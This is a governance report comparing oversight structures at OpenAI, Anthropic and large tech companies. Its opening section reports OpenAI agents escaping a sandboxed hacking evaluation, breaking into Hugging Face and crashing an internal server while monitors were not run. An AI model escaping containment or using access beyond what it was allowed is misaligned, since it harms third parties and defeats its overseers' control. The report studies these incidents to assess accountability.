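In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They had escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Not For Private Gain's assessment gives this sequence of events, drawn mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
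|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated begin to exchange messages |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

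About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that the agents were its own, and realised this only after Hugging Face reported the break-in. It normally uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these evaluations.

OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation but has not disclosed whether managers told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. If they did, the committee let the tests continue. If they did not, the committee had the authority to intervene but did not know about the problem, much like Blue Bell's directors before the listeria outbreak. Kolter's right to information offers limited protection here because it covers only what managers share with the PBC's board.

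The break-in also showed a limit to the committee's clearest power. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still training and testing the models, long before it would have asked for permission to release them. The SSC's remit includes model development, and it can demand measures to reduce risk. But the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and the document does not mention stopping a training run.

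In the safety-warning test, the structure works best when somebody finds the danger just before release and tells the committee, because the directors are not allowed to consider the lost revenue and the committee can refuse permission to release the model. If the danger is in continuing to train the model, the committee's authority is less certain, and it depends more on managers to warn it.

OpenAI's written safety policies have a related gap. Its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, also covers models that only its staff use. In May 2026 the company published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with state and European law. Not For Private Gain notes that this document applies mainly to models in public use and omits some of the older promises, including one to stop developing a model once it reaches certain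 critical capabilities. OpenAI has thus kept its strictest promises, including those most relevant to an escape during testing, outside the framework that California's SB 53 obliges it to follow.

### How far OpenAI has kept its promises

In its September assessment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated five as kept and "presumed" that OpenAI was keeping eight others, in most cases because nobody had published evidence either way. It judged three as potentially broken: that only the mission counts in safety decisions, that the Foundation is given enough resources, and that a majority of the PBC's directors are independent. It rated the remaining four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

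The coalition opposed the restructuring from the start, and its evidence on the first of those three is indirect. The July break-in shows that OpenAI managed a dangerous test badly, but not that any director weighed profit against safety, because staff may have misjudged the risk. An outsider would need the board's minutes to know which happened.

The annual report could supply some of the missing information. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. Even a report published on time might reveal little, since the memorandum requires only that it "demonstrate" progress towards the mission, not that the company disclose how often the SSC intervened or what managers told it. OpenAI also has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval,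 or the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's powers.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

Only stockholders can enforce an ordinary PBC's duty to balance, but OpenAI's structure also gives state attorneys general a role in enforcement. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. In principle, either attorney general could go to court if the Foundation's directors kept a PBC board that was undermining the mission, or if the SSC approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

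This is an advantage only if an elected official chooses to use the power. In May 2026, the Economic Security Project published a coalition's call for Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The public, whose interests he represents, can ask him to act but cannot compel him to.

Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed before safety. He alleges that the company ignored its own policies and kept testing models after it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He also repeats the warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", almost certainly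 from the statement by Christiano, a current Foundation director.

Those criticisms concern how OpenAI governs itself, but the legal claims do not rest on the 2025 agreement. Bonta sued under California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable mission. The complaint's opening summary does not mention the SSC or the rule that only the mission counts. Bonta may have chosen these claims because they are easier to prove and do not require showing what any director was thinking.

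Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make it surrender profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. It could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, but the orders would probably still affect the company more than the fines.

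OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

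The suit also casts doubt on how much the attorney general learns from the agreement. OpenAI promised him regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, he still struggled to get basic facts about the incidents after a year of privileged access.

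### Whether safety includes the environment

The California memorandum does not mention the environment, energy or data centres. Whether it reaches environmental impact therefore depends on how one reads "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. A lawyer for the neighbours of a power plant could argue that polluted air is a safety issue in the ordinary sense, and that developing a model requires electricity. But the SSC's remit covers safety practices in developing and deploying models, and the memorandum elsewhere refers to the "safety and security of AI". The more natural reading is that the phrase covers the behaviour, misuse and theft of models.

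OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, also puts "AI infrastructure and energy" under a different heading from safety. The agenda is not a legal interpretation, but it suggests how managers would classify a decision about a data centre's power supply.

If OpenAI's board faced the turbine decision, it would therefore probably apply the ordinary PBC rule, which would allow it to choose the turbines. The SSC would have no obvious right to approve or block them. The Foundation would not have to consent either, because its approval is required mainly for changes to the PBC's charter, voting shares and governance rules, and for sales of major assets. The Foundation could replace directors whose environmental choices it disliked, but nine of its own directors would have made those choices.

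OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity", which includes the plant's neighbours and everyone whom climate change will harm. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the public, and an attorney general could argue that they neglect those duties if they let the PBC pollute heavily. The directors would reply that getting computing power sooner also serves the mission. A court would probably defer to them, because the mission does not specify how to weigh the benefits of AGI against the damage done in building it.

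Classifying energy as a safety matter might not help the neighbours either. The directors could no longer choose turbines for profit, but they would also have to disregard "any other interest" outside the mission. They would consider the neighbours' health only as part of humanity's benefit, whereas the ordinary PBC rule requires them to consider it in its own right.

Some directors also have financial interests in the choice of power supply. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's stake in Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants, at about $1.7 billion, and reports that OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity from it. Another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, leads an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, according to Not For Private Gain. Neither interest would necessarily favour gas turbines. But if such ties affected a majority of the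 directors voting on a power contract, a court could review the deal more strictly than an ordinary business decision.

OpenAI rents much of its computing from other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle. The owner of a data centre often chooses how to power it, so in many cases OpenAI's board would not make that decision. OpenAI could insist on cleaner electricity in its contracts, but the 2025 agreements do not require it to.

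## Control by a trust and by founders: Anthropic

Two special shares, rather than a parent charity, determine who controls Anthropic, which first sold stock to the public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds one and uses it to elect four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold the other, which gives them a majority in nearly every other stockholder vote. The trustees are more separate from the board than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are, but they cannot block a model or a power plant. The founders can apparently also overrule the trustees if Anthropic's employees agree.

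### The trust as designed in 2023

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic noted that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) let directors consider the public's interests but gave the public no way to hold them to account. Anthropic expected this lack of accountability to matter more as a company's externalities grew, and it thought the externalities of AI might be larger than any before. It therefore created a new kind of stockholder that could vote for directors but had no financial reason to favour profit.

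John Morley, a Yale law professor, designed the arrangement with two lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the LTBT is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a stated purpose, in this case the same one as the company's. A trust usually holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT holds Class T stock, which is worth almost nothing but carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original plan, the LTBT would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and would have a majority within four years.

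Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, although it may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. The company must also give them advance notice of certain major actions.

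A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so the trust agreement lets the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough do so. This means that only the parties the trust is supposed to check can take the trustees to court for neglecting the mission. Morley and colleagues cite Delaware's statute on non-charitable purpose trusts, so the state's attorney general probably has no supervisory role like the one over the OpenAI Foundation.

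Under the 2023 design, trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of its members, with the board. As a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not expect to get everything right on the first attempt.

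Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of the supermajority. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because a failsafe that needs 95% of the votes is much harder to use than one that needs 60%.

### The five classes of stock

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new structure that would give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the share offering, sets out five classes of stock:

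- **Class A**, which the public can buy, carries one vote per share.
- **Class N** gives the same financial rights but generally no vote. Its holders are mainly business partners.
- **Class F** is a single share, owned by a company that belongs to the seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- **Class T** is the trust's single share.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the founders. It has no financial value and a vote only on "certain limited matters".

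The offering closed on November 20 at $83 a share, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes the final prospectus, which keeps the founders' 50.1% and gives the trust four of the seven board seats. The main decisions now fall to these groups:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust (one of these seats needs a further approval) |
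| Electing the other three | Stockholders in the general vote, where the founders have 50.1% |
| Ordinary stockholder resolutions | Stockholders in the general vote |
| Certain limited matters | Employees also have a vote |
| Choosing new trustees | The current trustees, by majority, after notifying a board committee |
| Strategy, model releases and power supply | The board and the managers it oversees |

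Four of the seven founders can decide the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class F share lasts until fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

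Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but control most general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Neither these gifts nor selling more stock to the public would reduce the founders' voting power. The pledge should weaken their financial reason to put profit first, although each would still keep about $4 billion of stock at the offer price.

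Founder control is common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because one holder has more than half the votes for directors in the general election. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, and don't have to leave pay and board nominations to them. The exemption is optional, and the trust could still choose independent people for its four seats.

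Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. These holders did gain one right when the company listed. Those with about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million at the offer price, can now sue over a failure to balance profit against other interests.

### Who can overrule the trust

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, the charter that applied just before the offering did not let other stockholders overrule the trust. The trust's stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The company also had not published a separate voting agreement, which loops warned might restrict whom the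 trust could appoint.

The preliminary prospectus appeared later that month. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, concluded from it that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the employees' stock as carrying votes on "specified protections", which fits Mowshowitz's reading.

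If that reading is right, the failsafe has passed to the founders. In 2023 it protected stockholders in general, including outside investors who might think the trustees were neglecting profit. After the offering, nobody can win a general vote against the founders if they are united. Amazon and Google, which Zinner reports held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, have no general vote. The founders can therefore protect the trust from investors who want to abolish it. But they also lead the company that the trust is meant to check, and they need only their employees' support to overrule it.

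It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and might defend the trust if it acted on a serious warning. But they also own stock and work for the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. That board had not convincingly explained its decision to them, and a trust that wanted employees' support would have to explain itself better.

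The structure makes it harder for Anthropic to drop its public purpose. The founders can block the stockholder vote needed to give up PBC status, and directors chosen by the trust can block the board's approval if they hold a majority and vote together.

### The directors and trustees so far

The trust has used its right to appoint directors several times. It first appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in 2024, and then Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February 2026. No other group had a seat to fill, so loops infers that the trust appointed him. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

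In February, the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors, more than a year before its deadline. It filled all four seats when Narasimhan joined, but Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, two of whom were the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie. The trust's directors had therefore held a majority for less than two months. The trustees could have restored it at any time by filling the seat, and their delay suggests that they did not expect a close vote on anything important.

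Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other four in 2023 were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of the US arm of Effective Ventures, another charity; and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

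Shah's fellow trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in July 2026 and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Anthropic (2026) said Bernanke would help it anticipate how AI affects jobs and economies. None of the four has made a career in AI safety research, although the company lists that field first among the trust's areas of expertise. If managers and safety staff disagreed about whether a test of a model could be trusted, the trustees would need someone else's advice to judge who was right.

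The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. They elect one another, so the company cannot simply drop an inconvenient trustee. This makes them more independent than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

No public evidence shows that the trust has ever changed one of Anthropic's decisions. Its advice is private, so it may have changed some without outsiders knowing. By comparison, testimony in Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested delays. Anthropic could publish how often the trust has objected to a decision, and what happened next, without revealing confidential details.

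### Disagreement over the design

In 2023 Anthropic argued that the trust would change directors' incentives, because directors who know that the trust can remove them have a reason to take the public's interests seriously in every decision, even if the trustees never intervene. It said, for example, that the trust could make sure the company's leaders had reasons to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market. The company did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

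Anthropic also argued that safety and commercial success often support each other, and Morley and colleagues attribute the same belief to its founders. The company believes it needs to build leading models to do useful safety research, and must remain a serious competitor to influence other developers. Trustees who ignored profit might weaken the company without making AI safer, because rivals would carry on. This explains why the trust's purpose includes stockholders' interests as well as the public's. The argument is plausible for many decisions, but it is least helpful when safety conflicts with the company's competitive position, because it can then justify continuing as easily as stopping.

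Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom Frazier interviewed about the prospectus in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), has long been more sceptical. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, he argued in *Harvard Business Review* that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive. The shares alone do not show whether he is right about Anthropic, because investors and business partners can pressure a company without votes. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, although there is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision.

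Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", meaning its members could run a company responsibly but may not understand the dangers specific to advanced AI. He also thinks the prospectus plays down those dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A board that accepts this will find it very hard to stop the work because of a warning.

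ABC News reported that outside experts told the Associated Press the company also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Measuring public benefit is harder than measuring profit, particularly when a company's leaders already believe their product is good for humanity.

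Much of this disagreement depends on how much one trusts the founders. People who think the founders care more about safety than any outside trustee would may welcome their power to overrule the trust, but if they are right, the trust adds little while the founders remain in charge. For those who doubt the founders, the trust matters most when it opposes them, which is also when the founders would have the strongest reason to overrule it. The structure protects best against investors with no interest in the mission taking over the board, and that protection seems strong for as long as the founders stay.

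### A safety warning at Anthropic

If Anthropic's board learned of a serious danger in a model, the directors could delay its release at stockholders' expense, as the directors of any PBC could. But they could also consider the lost revenue, which OpenAI's charter must forbid in safety decisions. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trust has no power to halt a release. Popular AI reports that the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

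The trustees could still ask for the evidence, advise the directors and, as a last resort, replace the directors they had appointed. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, also required managers to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees receive warnings through such arrangements but do not get a vote.

Replacing directors might take too long to stop an imminent release, and the new directors would have to decide for themselves whether to stop it. The trust's threat to remove directors is more useful against a board that has neglected safety for months. When a warning is urgent, the outcome depends almost entirely on whom the trust has already appointed. If all four of its directors agreed to delay a model, they could outvote the other three. The founders might then try to overrule the trust, but they would first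 need the employees' support, and the board's decision would remain in effect while they sought it.

The company's finances could make those four votes harder to get. Zinner reports that Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private share sale, so it could survive a short delay. A pause long enough to make customers leave would be much harder to afford.

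### What the stated purpose means for pollution

Anthropic's charter commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's "long-term benefit". The words "responsible" and "long-term" support an environmental argument somewhat better than OpenAI's mission does. Carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 will still be warming the planet centuries later, and the people it harms are part of humanity. A director could reasonably conclude that building AI responsibly includes limiting the pollution from its power supply.

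Anthropic's explanation of the trust partly supports this reading. In 2023 the company named factory pollution as a common example of an externality, and argued that ordinary governance serves the public badly when externalities are large. But it used pollution only to explain the concept. The harms it expected from AI were national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity's survival, and it wanted the trust to concentrate on extreme events. A power plant that causes a modest but predictable amount of illness every year is unlikely to count as one.

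Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which defines how the company will judge its success, suggests similar priorities. It has five goals, or "pillars":

1. Researchers solve the technical problems of AI safety.
2. Safe practice becomes universal, with laws to support it.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI increases prosperity and human flourishing.
5. Everyone shares AI's benefits.

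None of the headings is specifically environmental. Clean air could come under human flourishing, but a company that wanted investors to judge it on its emissions would probably have given emissions their own heading. Anthropic goes beyond Delaware law in other ways, by making the report public and promising a new one every year. The report also ends with a commentary by the trust.

In the turbine test, Anthropic's directors could therefore choose gas about as easily as the directors of any other PBC, and the trustees could not veto the plant. The prospectus leaves strategy to the board. The known examples of actions that require advance notice to the trust include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and none concerns energy.

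The trustees would have some influence even without removing any directors. They could ask how much the turbines would pollute and what a cleaner supply would cost, since the trust's purpose covers people materially affected by the company's conduct. They could urge the board to choose the cleaner supply and, if it chose gas, criticise that decision in their commentary in the annual report. Criticism from the body that elects most of the board would embarrass the company and might persuade directors who wanted to keep their seats.

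If that failed, the trustees could appoint directors who cared more about pollution, but those directors would oversee the whole company, including the safety of its models. The trustees would be reluctant to remove a director with good judgment about dangerous AI because of a vote on turbines. Any body whose main power is to choose directors would face the same problem. An environmental duty would need a separate mechanism, such as a charter limit on emissions or a requirement that the trust approve large fossil-fuel projects.

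## Board committees, shareholder votes and employee pressure

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are listed companies with no trust or parent charity to choose their directors. Their boards handle AI as they do other business, by dividing the work among committees. Shareholders vote at an annual meeting, and employees put pressure on managers. Each of these groups can object to a data centre as well as to an AI model. But committees usually only advise the board, most shareholder votes do not bind it, and employees have no vote.

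### Committees for AI and the environment

A board committee is a small group of directors who examine particular subjects in more detail than the full board has time for. Its charter lists those subjects, so managers know what to report to it. Microsoft's web page *Reporting governance and approach* quotes the charter of the company's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which helps the board oversee both environmental sustainability and responsible AI. The committee also covers privacy, digital safety, competition law, trade and national security.

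Alphabet, Google's parent company, has instead made its committee charters less explicit about social and environmental risks. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), the text of a shareholder proposal, quotes an earlier charter under which the Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw sustainability and civil and human rights, among other risks. In October 2025 the board split that committee's work between an audit committee and a new risk and compliance committee. Neither Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* nor its *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter mentions AI, human rights or the environment.

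| Company | Who oversees AI risk | Who oversees environmental matters |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | The same committee |
| Alphabet in 2023 | No committee by name, though one covered privacy and human rights | Audit and Compliance Committee |
| Alphabet since October 2025 | The full board | No committee by name |

Meta has assigned AI to a board committee, according to SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that works with responsible investors. As of 2024, Meta's audit and risk oversight committee covered environmental sustainability, as did Amazon's nominating and corporate governance committee. Amazon's board opposed a proposal for a separate AI committee, and shareholders rejected it that year.

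Alphabet's board argues in the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that the whole board is responsible for AI, including its risks to human rights, and has the technical knowledge to oversee it. This argument has some merit, since AI is now central to Alphabet's business and a committee might let the other directors stop paying attention. But when the whole board is responsible for a subject, no particular director has to prepare for the discussion or follow up afterwards. The reorganisation did not add any people either, as the same three directors make up both the new committee and the Audit Committee. The new committee met once in 2025, while the Audit Committee met thirteen times.

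The charters also affect what directors would ask about gas turbines. Alphabet's Audit Committee oversees infrastructure, "particularly reliability, business continuity, and capacity", so it would ask whether the turbines could supply enough power. The Risk and Compliance Committee would ask whether they had permits. Neither committee has a clear instruction to consider lawful pollution, except as a risk to the company's reputation. Microsoft's committee does oversee emissions, but at the level of policies and programmes, so managers might never show it the contract for a single power plant. None of these committees has an explicit veto like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds over model releases.

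### How a warning reaches the directors

Directors can discuss only the risks they hear about. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, adapts a model that banks and other companies use to divide up risk management. The teams that build and release models are the first line of defence and must manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, advise those teams and challenge their judgments. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine.

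Microsoft has built much of the second line. Gadinis writes in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that the company's office for reviewing sensitive uses of AI can send cases as high as the chief executive. More than 400 Microsoft employees work on responsible AI, about half of them full-time. A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer meets quarterly and reports through the chief executive to the board committee.

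If safety staff want to delay a model that the chief executive wants to release, the directors may hear mainly the chief executive's account. Internal audit gives them a second source. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and take reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on the auditors' skill at spotting bad practices.

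The chair of Alphabet's Audit Committee must meet the head of internal audit separately at least once a quarter, and the committee can investigate any matter with full access to the company's records and staff. But the anonymous complaints procedure in the committee's charter covers only accounting, internal controls and auditing. An engineer who believed that managers had ignored a failed safety test would need another way to report it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide one for catastrophic risks, but not for complaints about emissions.

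In one respect, internal audit is better suited to the turbine decision than to the safety warning. An auditor can compare a plant's measured emissions with its permit, much as auditors do in other industries, but few auditors have the expertise to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. In both cases, though, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules and the law, and the board still decides how much harm to accept.

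### Ethics boards at Axon and Google

Some companies have set up ethics boards to get advice from outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, identifies five things a company must decide: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. Two well-known cases show how much these boards depend on their members and on whether their advice is binding.

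Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, agreed in 2019 to follow its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to the police. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, the 2021 survey, counts this as a success, but nothing obliged Axon to keep following the board's advice. In 2022 its chief executive announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon then paused the project. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognise faces.

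Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, little more than a week after creating it and before it had met. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. An ethics board gets much of its influence from public trust in its members, and Google had chosen the council's members without first finding out whether its own staff would accept them.

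### What a shareholder proposal can do

Shareholders of a listed American company can put their own proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. The company tells shareholders what they will vote on in a document called the proxy statement. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, a person who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can usually have a proposal of up to 500 words printed in that document. Someone who has held shares for only a year needs $25,000 worth. The company can leave a proposal out for any of several reasons, for instance because it concerns ordinary business.

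Most shareholder proposals request something, often a report, rather than order the board to act. Directors manage the company, so a resolution instructing them to reject gas turbines would probably be invalid. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can still feel pressure to take proposals seriously. The 2021 survey cites evidence that proposals on environmental and social issues can change a company's behaviour even when they fail.

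Shareholders' strongest power is to replace directors, but this is expensive and rare. According to the survey, activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats.

Shareholder proposals are almost useless for responding to an urgent safety warning, because they must be submitted months before the annual meeting and the company may have released the model long before the vote. They are better suited to power supply, because a company that builds data centres for years makes many similar decisions. A large vote for a proposal could affect later power plants even if it might not stop the current one.

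### Easier exclusion

A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal from its ballot used to ask the SEC's staff to agree that it could. This review sometimes protected shareholders. For example, the SEC stopped Amazon from excluding proposals about its facial recognition service, although the proposals then failed. In February 2025 the staff issued guidance that made it easier to exclude proposals on issues of little significance to the particular company. That November they announced that they would stop reviewing most exclusion requests for the coming proxy season.

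The change had a visible effect at Amazon, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude one proposal in each year, and Meta tried to exclude two in 2025 and none in 2026, so not every company took advantage of the staff's absence.

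The SEC went further on September 16, 2026, when it proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) reports. The proposed rule, SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. A shareholder could still raise a matter at the meeting, but the company could more often use absent shareholders' proxy votes to defeat it, unless those shareholders opted out.

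State law can be much more restrictive. A 2025 Texas law lets some listed companies require anyone making a shareholder proposal to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the total, which would shut out most of the religious orders and small funds that file proposals on AI. Companies could also keep the existing system. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). That promise is useful, but it is temporary and comes from a company without a controlling founder.

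### Votes on AI and data centres

Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen sharply. Glass Lewis calculates that such proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, even as the number of proposals grew. Support also fell at Microsoft. A proposal for a report on the risks of how the company sources data for AI won 36.19% in December 2024, according to *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, a page from PRI, a network of responsible investors. A similar proposal won 13.36% a year later (Microsoft, 2025).

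Alphabet's and Meta's figures need adjusting because their founders hold shares with ten votes each. At Alphabet, these Class B shares make up 6.9% of all shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%. Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial-data company, estimates them by assuming that every Class B share opposed every shareholder proposal. For example, the proposal on oversight of AI data won 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes, or 12.2%. On that assumption, removing the 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves 4.01 billion and raises support to 37.6%.

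The table applies the same method to Alphabet's 2025 votes, using the raw counts in TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* and the 2026 number of Class B shares. Meta's figures are minimums because its founders held 60.8% of the votes in 2026, so outside shareholders cast at most 39.2%, and less if some did not vote.

| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Official support | Estimate without the founders' or Class B votes |
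|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI data sourcing | 36.2% | No ten-vote shares |
| Amazon, 2025 | Data centres and climate goals | 20.1% | No ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Climate goals | 8.2% | About 25% |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Oversight of AI data | 12.3% | About 37% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Oversight of AI data | 13.4% | No ten-vote shares |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% | No ten-vote shares |
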